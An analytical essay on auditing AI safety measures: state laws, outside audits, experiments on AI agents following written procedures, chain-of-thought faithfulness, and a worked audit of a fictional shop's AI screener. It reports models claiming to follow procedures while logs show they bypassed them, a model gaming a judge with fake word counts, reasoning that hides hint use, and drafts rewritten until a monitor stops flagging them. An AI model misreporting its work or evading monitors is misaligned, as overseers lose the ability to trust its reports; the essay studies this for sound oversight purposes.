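California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, but they choose its thresholds and safeguards themselves. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

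In a simple model where a firm cares only about money, a $1 million fine deters it from faking a control only if the control costs less than $1 million, even when the authorities are certain to find out. Monitoring a large training run may cost far more. However, bad publicity and lost customers could matter more to a developer than the fine.

The EU's AI Act goes somewhat further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign the code promise to write a framework, report on their models to the EU's AI Office, and proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable by criteria they defined in advance. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

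| What the law can enforce | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of a framework | Yes, to the public | Yes, to the AI Office |
| Following the company's own framework | Yes | Yes, for companies that sign the code |
| Keeping risk below a level set by law | No | No fixed level, but the Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model |

Neither law necessarily covers every promise a company has made. OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet these legal duties. It applies to released models but only in some cases to models OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI says its better-known Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. A company might therefore break a promise in its main framework without violating the framework that a regulator enforces, though California's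 ban on misleading statements could still apply.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misaligned behaviour. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project said OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required those safeguards at that level. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own over long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI's reading may be right, but a rule is a weak restraint if the company that wrote it can decide what it means after seeing the evaluation results.

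### The proposal for outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims. The purpose of the audit would determine how much access auditors have to model internals, training processes, decision records and staff interviews. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, so an audit would cover both the research runs that OpenAI failed to contain and management's replies to its safety advisers.

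The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
- AAL-2 requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. The paper sets it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
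- AAL-3 and AAL-4 leave progressively less to trust. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Neither level is feasible yet.

For now, even a good audit could not rule out that a developer had misled its auditors. An audit at AAL-1 could resemble the paper audit of surgical checklists in Adelaide, whose auditors relied on the staff's own notes. Brundage and colleagues recognize the danger that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". They want auditors to choose their own measures, criteria that companies cannot game, and findings that lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. Under that last rule, an audit approving OpenAI's network restrictions on 19 September would have lapsed the next day.

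The proposal is less definite about who should pay auditors. To protect their independence, it calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. It also recommends an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. It calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients, but does not require such a system to be in place before audits begin. In Gujarat, where audits became more honest, the reforms included central payment from the beginning.

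Auditors would depend more on each client in the AI industry than in Gujarat, where an auditor who lost one client could find others among the state's many plants. Only about a dozen companies have frontier safety frameworks, and an auditor paid equally by four of them would lose a quarter of its income if one left. Unannounced rechecks would also be harder, because a second team of auditors would need the same confidential access and perhaps months of work. Several of the paper's authors belong to organisations that evaluate AI models or certify products. These organisations could gain business from the proposal, but their work also gives the authors practical knowledge of how developers treat outsiders.

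An outside reviewer can depend on a developer for access even if the developer pays it no fee. After security incidents involving its models, Anthropic agreed to a review by METR for an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend by mutual agreement. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, and it may well do so. But under these terms, METR needs Anthropic's consent to continue past the eighth week, even if it has found something serious.

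## Experiments on whether written rules and stated reasons govern what AI systems do

Unlike METR's review of Anthropic, experiments on a released AI model do not need the developer's consent. Researchers can also make a comparison that is impossible in an operating theatre. A surgical team cannot operate on the same patient twice, once with a checklist and once without. A researcher can give a model the same task a hundred times from the same starting point, include a rule in half of the runs, and compare what the model does. A new session starts with no memory of the earlier ones, so the two halves differ only in the rule and in chance. The effect of the rule is

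P(behaviour | do(rule present)) − P(behaviour | do(rule absent))

which is the test for causal role applied to a written instruction. Researchers can also take away a tool, move a rule from the instructions into code, or rewrite part of a model's reasoning and let it continue.

Many of these systems are agents, which act by calling tools such as a file reader or a payment service. Software logs each call, regardless of what the model writes about it. These logs give researchers an independent measurement that Adelaide's checklist auditors did not have.

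### Agreeing to a procedure and skipping it

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested instructions about method, such as "open each file individually using the Read tool". The models had 50 files to check. They could open them one at a time or make a single batch call that covered them all. The study's metric is

compliance gap = verbal compliance rate − actual compliance rate

The verbal rate is the share of sessions in which the model's text claims to follow the procedure, and the actual rate is the share in which it did so according to the log. The difference between the two rates is a gap between the model's own reports and its logged behavior.

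Shin ran ten sessions with each model under each of four wordings. Under the default wording, no model opened the files individually in any session, although at least 90 percent of the replies claimed compliance. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and bypassed it in all ten sessions. The table shows the average share of files that each model opened individually under the other three wordings.

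| Model | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 70% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48% | 62% |

All six models are far less capable than current models such as GPT-6 Astra. Shin quotes the default wording only as "check these files", which does not forbid a batch call. The models had probably received the procedure as well, since they agreed to follow it, but it took firmer wording to change what they did. An explicit ban raised compliance to 90 percent or more in four of the six. A single mid-session correction worked in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it. Written rules can therefore strongly affect what models do, and the figure of 0 percent applies to only one wording.

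Mentioning a deadline gives a model a reason to take the shortcut, yet it raised average compliance to 75 percent, more than the explicit ban did. GPT-4o opened about half the files individually when the prompt mentioned a deadline and none when it banned batch reading. With ten sessions per cell, some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, a company that had seen the ban work on Claude Sonnet 4 would have been wrong to rely on it for GPT-4o.

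Shin also took the batch tool away from three models. Their average compliance rose from 0 to 74.7 percent, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini at 100 percent and Llama at 24 percent. This is good evidence that the available tools control the behaviour, but weak evidence about the instruction, because a model without a batch tool might open files one by one even if nobody had told it to.

Removing the shortcut does not always help. In another task, the models had to scan documents for personal data, mask it and then analyse the documents. Even without a batch tool, they followed this procedure only 4 percent of the time. When told to record a reason for each decision, they did so 97 percent of the time. Shin argues that this is because developers train models on people's ratings of their text, which reward a written reason but not a masking step that the raters don't see. This fits the results,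 but Shin did not test it by varying the models' training. Recording a reason may also be easier, because it only requires writing more text.

### Whether the text can reveal the gap

Nine people without special expertise then read the text of 29 items from these experiments, without the logs, and judged whether each model had complied fully, partly or only in words. In each of the 15 sessions where the model really had complied, fewer than five of the nine recognised it. This may be no worse than guessing. If nine people guess at random among three labels, five or more will pick the right one only about 14 percent of the time, so they would miss all 15 about one time in ten. Six AI models judged the same items and got 40 to 53 percent right on average, and 60 percent at best, compared with 33 percent for guessing. A program that read the logs was right at least 95 percent of the time.

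Shin goes further and argues that no reader of the text, human or AI, could ever reliably detect the gap. The argument has four steps:

1. A judgement based only on the text Y cannot contain more information about the behaviour B than Y does. This is a standard theorem, the data processing inequality.
2. Subtract from B the best prediction of it that the text allows, E[B | Y], and call the remainder D.
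3. Assume that D is statistically independent of Y.
4. Then no judgement based on Y contains any information about D, which is how the proof defines the gap.

The theorem about information is sound, but it covers only what remains after subtracting everything the text reveals. Suppose models comply in 80 percent of sessions where the reply lists a finding for each file, and in 10 percent of those where it gives only a summary. A reader who knows these rates can use the reply to judge compliance much more accurately than by guessing.

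The independence assumption also fails in this example. If compliance counts as 1 and a violation as 0, the remainder is 0.2 or −0.8 after a list and 0.9 or −0.1 after a summary, so it depends on the text. For any yes-or-no behaviour, the assumption holds only if the text fully determines the behaviour or if the chance of compliance is the same whatever the text says. Unless the text fully determines the behaviour, Shin therefore assumes what the proof is meant to show. The advice to keep logs doesn't depend on the proof, since the logs were far more accurate than any reader.

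Training can also make a model's text more informative. OpenAI's *how confessions can keep language models honest* describes a model that follows its answer with a confession, which OpenAI rewards only for honesty. Admitting a violation in the confession raises the model's reward. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in about 4.4 percent of all cases, averaged over tests meant to provoke violations. The share of violations it failed to admit could be much higher. If it had broken the rules in 20 percent of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit 22 percent of its violations. OpenAI found that confessions were more likely to fail when the model was confused about the task than when it had misbehaved intentionally.

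Training can also make text less informative. In one experiment, OpenAI used a judge that was bad at counting to reward answers with a set number of words in each sentence. The model learned to write the required number, such as "(12)", beside sentences of a different length, and the judge became worse at detecting violations. A judge may be unreliable even without such pressure. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) tested four small AI models on assessing 49 exchanges against regulatory criteria. Their assessments matched the reference annotations 51.5 to 69.1 percent of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 points.

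### Newer tests of written rules

Later models still fail to follow procedures. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, on invented procedures that required between 2 and 50 tool calls. A program compared the log of each model's calls with the procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94 percent of runs but passed only 15 percent of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Qwen3-Next-80B passed 69 percent of those checks, the most of any model, but gave the right answer in only 43 percent of runs. An evaluator who scored only the answers would have strongly preferred DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's violations may be harmless, because a model can fail the check by making several calls at once when the procedure lists them in sequence.

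Elkoussy and Perez also asked models to find functions and classes in 16 software projects. In some runs, they gave the models a strict prompt to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse. With this prompt, the share of answers that were correct and fully supported by retrieved files rose from 0 to 0.3 percent for one of the two larger models and from 0 to 3.4 percent for the other. Both often answered correctly without full support, apparently from memory of their training data. The check for support was demanding, since a single file path missing from the retrieved material made an answer unsupported. But models could easily pass it by refusing, and most of the improvement in supported answers came from refusals.

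*MANTRA* (2026) tested six models on 285 tasks and found that none followed procedures very reliably. Of the failed checks, 76 percent involved a call that the model never made. Weaker models often changed data before reading it.

In other experiments, written rules had larger effects but did not fully control what the models did. For *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), researchers gave shopping agents a card stating when a particular user wanted them to buy and when to ask first. Every model made fewer unauthorised purchases with the card, but those that had made the most without it still made many. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that putting the policy in the prompt cut the violation rate in risky cases from 95.3 to 40.7 percent, with individual models ranging from 25 to 85 percent. Even a model that tries to follow a rule may break it if the prompt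 leaves out necessary facts, as when the rule forbids sending a file to outside contractors and the model sees only the recipient's name.

Stating a penalty for breaking a rule can make an AI system less likely to follow it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash obeyed a firmly worded rule 100 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned no penalty, 34 percent when it mentioned a low one, and 100 percent when it mentioned a high one. The simple economic model of a firm that weighs costs against fines cannot explain the drop, because in that model adding a penalty never makes cheating more attractive. One possible explanation is that a small fine makes the rule look like a fee for doing what it prohibits. Across all the wordings and penalties, compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent depending on the AI model.

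### Moving the rules from the prompt into code

A developer can also take some decisions away from the model. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, by researchers at the bank Santander, compared Llama 3.1 70B given a policy in its prompt with the same model working within rules enforced by code. Each condition used 300 invented banking cases. In the coded version, software rules called "hard gates" decided clear cases, such as declining any case with a risk score above 0.9 and a sanctions flag, or deferring any case whose file was less than 15 percent complete. Gates decided about a third of the cases in the baseline condition.

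The share of deferrals with no useful content fell from 27.3 to 7.4 percent. The researchers measured this with a checklist that awards points for features such as a number, a named regulatory flag, the phrase "due to" or a length of more than 30 words. They counted a deferral as empty if it scored below 0.3 for either specificity or explanation. But when a gate deferred a case, the software wrote the reason from a template, and the researchers gave every template a perfect score without applying the checklist. About 41 percent of the deferrals that the model wrote were still empty.

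The overall rate of empty deferrals therefore depends mostly on how many deferrals came from templates. If 41 percent of the model's deferrals are empty and no templates are, an overall rate of 7.4 percent means the model wrote about 18 percent of all deferrals. If gates produced 90 percent of the deferrals, the rate would fall to about 4 percent without any improvement in the model's writing. A bank that set a target for this rate could meet it by adding templates, an example of Goodhart's law. The prompt-only model also deferred so few cases that the baseline difference was not statistically significant.

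The templates may still be useful. The printed example gives the file's completeness as 0.112 and the minimum as 0.15, so a reviewer knows what is missing. The example would score at most 0.7 for specificity on the study's checklist, because it names no regulatory flag and no detail such as the amount, but that is well above the cut-off.

Accuracy rose from 42 to 91 percent. This comparison favours the code, because the gates and the answer key use the same risk scores, flags and completeness figures. But the gates decided only 33 percent of cases, so they can account for at most 33 of the 49 points gained. Some other part of the system must have helped, perhaps the step that made the model choose among three candidate answers.

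When the researchers removed information from the files, accuracy under the coded rules fell to 39 percent, but only 9 percent of deferrals were empty. They regard this as their main evidence that good governance and good decisions are separate. Part of the separation comes from the scoring. Incomplete files trigger more templates, which score perfectly, but the answer key still lists the decision that suited the complete file, so a sensible deferral can count as an error.

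The researchers also removed components one at a time to see whether each was necessary:

| Change | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No quality check on the model's arguments | More empty deferrals | 7.4% → 10.9% |
| Model proposes its own candidate answers | More decisions that change when the case is reworded | 26.0% → 23.7% |
| Random seed visible to the model | Higher sensitivity score | 0.070 → 0.071 |
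| No option to defer | Fewer degraded files noticed | 55% → 50% |

The four tests do not support the paper's conclusion that every component is necessary. Only the quality check and the option to defer had a noticeable effect in the expected direction, and the effect of deferral was about three files out of 60. Letting the model propose its own candidates made decisions slightly more stable, contrary to the researchers' expectation. None of the tests removed the hard gates, which produced the perfect scores.

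Elkoussy and Perez provide a cleaner comparison, because the same program scored every run. When a call broke the procedure, their software blocked it and issued a warning, but let the call through if the model repeated it. Compliance improved in five of the seven models, and in DeepSeek-V4-Flash the score rose from 0.60 to 0.87. Two strong models did slightly worse. A stricter version, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, was the worst setting for four models because they could no longer recover. In real work, stopping halfway could also leave a transaction incomplete.

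Code can guarantee that an agent follows a rule only where the code can intervene. The guarantee in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) holds only if the software monitors every channel through which a relevant action could reach the outside world. For example, blocking an agent's payment tool would not stop the agent from paying through a web browser. OpenAI's research monitoring had a similar gap before the Hugging Face break-in.

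### Whether an explanation depends on the model

Developers also offer explanations as a safety measure, so that a person can see why a system reached a decision. For image classifiers, a common explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most. In a 2018 paper, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested these maps by replacing a trained network's internal weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, and drawing the maps again. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal. Maps from some methods, including plain gradients, did change, but those from others, such as guided backpropagation, stayed much the same. The unchanged maps mostly traced edges in the picture and looked convincing to people whether or not the network worked.

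Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This "chain of thought" is easier to read than a saliency map, and developers use it to watch for deception and cheating. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tests whether the reasoning affects the answer. Jia and Mu took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the final answer is still right, the model has ignored or corrected the error, and if it is now wrong, the model has probably followed the error.

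Their main test used Gemma-2-9B, a small model, and more than 21,000 altered chains. The model ended with a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school mathematics, 22.3 percent on general knowledge and 40.9 percent on harder reasoning problems. Because the types of error differed between mathematics and the other subjects, the researchers also tried the same type on easy and hard tasks. They found that the difficulty of the task mattered much more than the type of error. Numerical errors led to a wrong answer about 16 times as often in multistep arithmetic as in school mathematics.

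A model that notices an error in its chain of thought and corrects it has used its reasoning, even though its answer stays the same. This weakens Jia and Mu's conclusion that reading the chain is uninformative on easy tasks because the model ignores it. They tried to separate ignoring from correcting with an AI judge, but the share of unaffected answers it labelled as ignoring ranged from 4 to 89 percent depending on its instructions. The rate of wrong answers is therefore much firmer evidence than any claim about how often the model ignored its own text.

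### Whether written reasoning reveals what drove the answer

A model's stated reasoning can influence its answer and still omit other influences on it. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option C, and checking whether the model switches to C and mentions the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models disclosed their use of hints in only 1 to 20 percent of cases. It also cites a 2026 study of 12 open-weight models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and depended more on how developers had trained them than on their size.

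These tests have to allow for answers that the hint did not cause. As *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out, a model may give the hinted answer because it would have chosen it anyway. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that adjusts for this:

share caused by the hint = (rate with hint − rate without hint) ÷ rate with hint

score = share of hinted answers that the monitor attributes to the hint ÷ share caused by the hint, up to a maximum of 1

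Suppose a model chooses C in 80 percent of runs with a hint and 20 percent without it. The hint then caused about 75 percent of the C answers in the runs with the hint. If a monitor reads the reasoning and attributes 30 percent of those C answers to the hint, the score is 0.30 ÷ 0.75, or 0.4. A monitor that flagged 75 percent of the answers at random would score a perfect 1, so researchers also need to count false alarms.

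Other tests do not need a hint. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes one kind that uses problems a model can solve only by one of a few known routes, so that a monitor can look for the route in the reasoning. In another kind, the monitor looks for evidence that the model used a known property of its output, for example that an action would be harmful. DiffusionGemma did not misbehave on the one public dataset of this second kind, so the researchers had no cases to examine.

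### Artificial tasks and changing models

Most of these experiments use tasks that researchers invented so that they would know the right answer. In *AgentLTL*, the tools have names like "tool_a" and do simple arithmetic, and Santander's cases do not come from real customers. Real tools return errors and ambiguous results, which might make models follow procedures less closely. But models may follow procedures more closely when they handle a medical record than when they handle a meaningless number. Jia and Mu inserted errors that a model would be unlikely to write itself, so the rates they measured may not apply to a model's ordinary mistakes.

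The studies also tested few models. Santander tested one, and Shin tested six, whose compliance with the same explicit ban ranged from 0 to 100 percent. An average of such varied results poorly predicts how a seventh model would behave. Companies can also change a model without notice and keep its name, so another researcher may be unable to repeat the test.

Further training can change the results quickly. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward based mainly on whether it followed the procedure. On the full benchmark, its compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and its share of right answers rose from 13 to 57 percent. These gains included types of task it had not seen in training. It still got no answers right on the hardest type, which combined nested loops with branching.

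## How an auditor can test whether a measure controls anything

Auditors can seldom run comparisons as clean as those on AI models, because they have a few weeks, a limited budget and only the access that a working organisation allows. It makes sense to start with checks that take hours and use more demanding ones only where doubt remains. The table lists eight steps roughly in order of effort, with estimates for a medium-sized software system.

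| Step | Effort | Links it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| State the decision the measure should change | Hours | None yet, but it fixes what to look for |
| Trace a few real cases | A day | Record to decision, decision to behaviour |
| Compare timestamps | A day | Record to decision |
| Count stops and overrides | A day | Record to decision, decision to behaviour |
| Look for identical texts and bunched values | Days | Measurement to record |
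| Measure through an independent channel | Weeks | Condition to measurement |
| Run seeded tests | Weeks | All four |
| Vary the measure at random | Months | All four, and sometimes the effect on harm |

An invented online shop illustrates the steps. It sells household goods and uses an AI system to draft its replies to customers by email and live chat. Some drafts are unsafe because they reveal another customer's address or give dangerous advice, such as how to bypass the cut-out switch on a heater. A second AI model, the screener, gives each draft a danger score from 0 to 1. The shop's dashboard shows "100% of outputs screened".

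### Stating the decision and checking the design

The auditor first asks the manager and the chief engineer to complete the sentence "If the screener gives a draft a high score, then..." The manager believes that a human agent always rewrites the draft. The engineer explains that the system holds any draft scoring 0.80 or more, and that the agent may rewrite it or release it unchanged. The shop's written policy requires it only to screen every output, so the shop could comply without ever holding a message.

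*AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing American public companies' controls over financial reporting, distinguishes between a control's design and its operation. A control has design effectiveness if it would prevent or detect serious errors when people with the necessary authority and competence operate it as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if it works as designed and the people running it have that authority and competence. For example, a well-designed fire door lacks operating effectiveness if someone has wedged it open.

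Auditors have to check the design first, because a measure can operate as designed and still control nothing if the design only produces a score. A policy of scoring every draft and doing nothing with the scores would fail this check, however reliably the screener ran. The engineer's version passes as described, because a score of 0.80 or more stops the draft until a human agent has dealt with it. The auditor writes that down as the claim to test.

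### Tracing cases in both directions

Next, the auditor follows a few cases through the system, which accountants call a walkthrough. An accountant follows one transaction from its origin to the company's books, using the same documents and software as the staff, and questions the staff at each important point. At the shop, a good question for a human agent is how spending ten minutes on a held message affects their performance figures.

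The auditor picks ten flagged drafts from the log and looks up what each customer received. Agents had rewritten six of them. The other four had reached customers unchanged, all by live chat. Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate, but these four show that a high score does not always stop a message.

Then the auditor works backward from 40 messages that customers received, looking for a score for each. Two have none because they went out through a messaging app that the shop added in June, which does not pass through the screener. The dashboard divides the number of drafts scored by the number sent to the screener, so it would show 100 percent even if most messages took another route. A sample drawn from the log can't reveal this, because it will never include a message that the log omits.

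The kind of evidence matters as well as the number of cases. The PCAOB ranks four kinds, from weakest to strongest:

1. Inquiry: the auditor asks the engineer whether the system holds flagged drafts.
2. Observation: the auditor watches the system hold one.
3. Inspection: the auditor reads the log of held drafts.
4. Re-performance: the auditor runs the screener again on a saved draft and compares the scores.

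An auditor cannot conclude from inquiry alone that a control works. The standard makes one exception, for an auditor who has already tested the control during the year, sees little risk that it has since stopped working, and only needs to update the result.

The ranking applies only to evidence about the same question, so an auditor could have the best kind of evidence about one link and none about the other three. For example, re-performance at the shop would be strong evidence that the log contains the screener's true scores, but it would not show whether those scores track danger or whether the system acts on them.

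### Timestamps, stops and overrides

A check can't influence a decision made before it. The auditor asks when each score arrived and when each message went out, for all 200,000 replies in September's log. Every email went out after its score arrived, but 36,000 of the 120,000 chat replies went out before theirs. The engineers had set the chat system to wait at most two seconds for a score before sending the reply, so that a slow screener would not hold up customers. When a late score arrived, the system logged it and the dashboard counted the reply as screened.

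The messaging app's bill shows another 11,000 messages, so the shop sent 211,000 in total and had a score in time for 164,000 of them, or 78 percent. The reporting gap is 22 points.

The two timestamps may come from different computers whose clocks differ by a second or more, which matters when the limit is two seconds. The auditor can check by sending a marked message through both computers and comparing the times they record. Even then, a score timestamped before the decision shows only that the score could have affected it.

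To see whether it did, the auditor counts what happened to September's flagged drafts:

| | Flagged | Agent rewrote it | Agent released it unchanged | Sent before the score arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 800 | 760 | 40 | 0 |
| Chat | 1,200 | 456 | 24 | 720 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,216 | 64 | 720 |

Only the 64 releases are overrides, because nobody decided to send the other 720. Reporting only that 39 percent of flagged drafts were sent unchanged would hide this difference. Agents released 5 percent of the drafts they saw, which may be sensible, and the PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite some deviations. But most of the flagged chat replies went out before anyone could review them. Long replies take longer to score and more often contain instructions, so the replies that most needed screening were the most likely to miss it.

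The counts are harder to interpret for the screener's separate warning about other customers' personal details, which did not go off in September. The AI system may not have leaked any, the warning may not work, or engineers who know about the warning may be taking more care to keep personal details out of the drafts.

The PCAOB's inspections of audit firms are ambiguous in the same way. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026) describes astonishing improvements in the results of the four largest firms. According to the article, the firms may have become much better or a deregulatory government may have made their inspector more lenient, but any explanation is speculative because the PCAOB's internal processes are not public.

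The auditor should not record a measure that has not triggered as either working or broken. A seeded test, in which the auditor deliberately introduces a case the measure should catch, can at least show whether it would respond. The test does not show whether the measure deters anyone, since even a dummy security camera deters thieves until they learn it is fake. To measure deterrence, the auditor would have to compare how people behave when they believe the measure is active and when they don't.

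### Identical texts and bunched values

Agents must write a reason whenever they release a flagged draft. Of the 64 reasons, 51 read "Reviewed, OK". The shop's software may suggest this phrase, so the auditor checks parts of the record that should differ from case to case. In 40 of those 51 cases, the agent released the draft within five seconds of opening it, too fast to read a typical reply of 120 words.

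The accountants' institute AICPA recommends a similar approach in its guidance on reviewing SOC 2 audits. According to the Journal of Accountancy, one file is often not enough. A reviewer who sees signs of risk may choose about five audits led by different partners and compare them with each other and with the previous year's, since a copied report can look fine on its own. The reviewer concentrates on sections that call for judgement about the particular client, and looks for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) also lists the hours spent on an audit as a risk factor.

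Numbers can be suspicious in the same way. The auditor counts September's scores on either side of the 0.80 limit:

| | 0.75 to just under 0.80 | 0.80 to just under 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 1,900 | 240 |
| Chat | 410 | 370 |

The same screener scores email and chat drafts, so the email figures need an explanation. The engineer explains that, to save the agents work, the system rewrites any email draft that scores 0.80 or more and resubmits it, up to four times. Only a draft that fails all five attempts goes to an agent, and the log keeps only the last score. The system doesn't rewrite chat drafts this way because there isn't time.

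The record omits the high scores, which breaks the link from measurement to record even though nobody falsified a score. The rewriting could work very well as a safety measure if it removes the dangerous advice, but if it only changes the wording until the screener no longer detects the danger, it is adversarial Goodhart by software. The log can't show which of these happened, just as bunched pollution readings in Gujarat could have come from clean plants or from false reports.

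### Measuring through an independent channel

To find out, the auditor needs a measurement of danger that doesn't come from the screener. Two outside readers who know the products but can't see the scores read three random samples of 400 messages that customers had received:

| Messages | Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Emails with a final score from 0.75 to just under 0.80 | 48 (12%) |
| Chat replies with a score in the same range | 16 (4%) |
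| Emails with a score below 0.50 | 2 (0.5%) |

An email just below the limit is three times as likely to be unsafe as a chat reply with the same score. The first two rows would be about equal if a score meant the same thing after rewriting, so the rewriting probably makes some dangerous drafts look safe. At 12 percent, about 228 of the 1,900 emails in that range each month would be unsafe. This step tests the link from condition to measurement, which the earlier steps mostly assumed.

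Because the readers can also be wrong, the auditor should have both of them read some of the same messages and report how often they disagree. If the auditor uses an AI reader to save money, it should come from a different model family than the system that drafted the messages. Dussert cites a 2025 study of 2,245 profiles in which AI evaluators systematically preferred job applications written by models from their own family. Dussert suggests sending cases to a person when several AI judges disagree. This is a good use of a person's time, but it would miss errors that the judges share.

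Many auditors lack the access to get this far. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and public products. When a developer allows more access, it is usually under an individual contract whose terms are rarely public, and the developer can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

Auditors can partly remedy this by finding a channel that the organisation does not control. Anyone can write to a shop's customer service, and a former customer can hand over old emails. Brundage and colleagues propose that only some of the audit team see confidential material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and possible buyers.

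Auditors will still be refused some access. When this prevents them from testing a link, they should report the link as untested and name who refused. If they leave it out, readers will assume it passed.

### Seeded tests and the rule of three

A seeded test deliberately introduces a harmless violation to see whether the measure stops it. GAO ran one with its petrol-powered alarm clock. The shop's auditor can introduce a violation at two points in the chain and learns something different from each.

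The easier test changes the score and leaves the draft alone. With the engineer's help, the auditor takes 20 harmless drafts addressed to the auditor's own accounts, half of them emails and half chat replies, and replaces their scores with 0.95 without triggering a rewrite. The system holds all 20. It sends another 20 harmless drafts whose scores are left low. This comparison tests the score's causal role directly, and in these cases its effect on the decision to hold is 1. The test is not sufficient on its own, because the false scores arrive instantly and so bypass the delay that lets 720 flagged chat replies through each month.

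In the fuller test, the auditor changes the condition by writing 30 dangerous email drafts, again addressed to accounts that no customer uses, and feeding them in where the AI system's drafts normally enter. The screener scores all 30 above 0.80.

That is a good result, but less conclusive than it sounds. If the screener misses a share m of such drafts, the chance that it catches all n of them is

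(1 − m)ⁿ

The upper limit on the miss rate is the rate that would produce a perfect score only 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for m gives m ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 30 drafts with no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To lower the limit to 1 percent, the auditor would need 300 drafts with no misses.

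The auditor then lets the system go on to rewrite the same 30 drafts, and nine reach the auditor's inbox with the dangerous advice intact. A miss rate of 10 percent would be enough to explain this. If each draft is rewritten four times, and each rewrite stays dangerous and has an independent 10 percent chance of passing, about 34 percent of the drafts will get through (1 − 0.9⁴). If the auditor had recorded only the first scores, the report would have shown that the screener caught all 30.

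Nine failures in 30 put the true failure rate somewhere between about 15 and 49 percent. But the auditor doesn't need a precise figure to conclude that the email process fails. As the PCAOB notes, it generally takes less evidence to show that a control is not working than to show that it is.

To test the warning that never went off, the auditor also plants ten drafts containing an invented person's address. The screener misses all ten. It receives the text of the draft but not the customer's account, so it cannot determine whose address the draft contains. The auditor could have learned this on the first day just by asking what the screener receives.

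The rule of three covers only violations like the ones in the test. The auditor's 30 drafts were blatant violations, whereas the two unsafe emails with low scores politely assured customers that a recalled heater was safe to use. An auditor can make later seeds more realistic by basing them on unsafe messages that the readers found.

### Announced tests and tests that become targets

People behave better when they expect a test. If the shop knows that seeded drafts will arrive on Tuesday, it can put its best agents on duty and raise the time limit for the day. To prevent this, auditors usually announce that tests will happen but not when. Duflo and colleagues explain that in Gujarat the odds of a recheck were public but the dates were not. Expecting a test may also make people more careful all year, but that benefit lasts only as long as the tests continue.

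Duflo and colleagues also cite Rahman's 2012 theoretical work on a contract in which an employer runs a seeded test of the monitor by secretly changing some condition at random and checking whether the monitor reports the change. Duflo and colleagues did not need to change anything themselves, because pollution already varies enough for a second measurement to show whether the auditor really took the first.

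Someone at the shop still has to know about the tests, if only to stop a seeded draft from reaching a customer. One senior person outside customer service could hold a sealed list of the seeded drafts and their times. The auditor should also tell agents in general terms that such tests occur and that the shop won't punish individuals for missing one. Otherwise, agents may hide their real mistakes.

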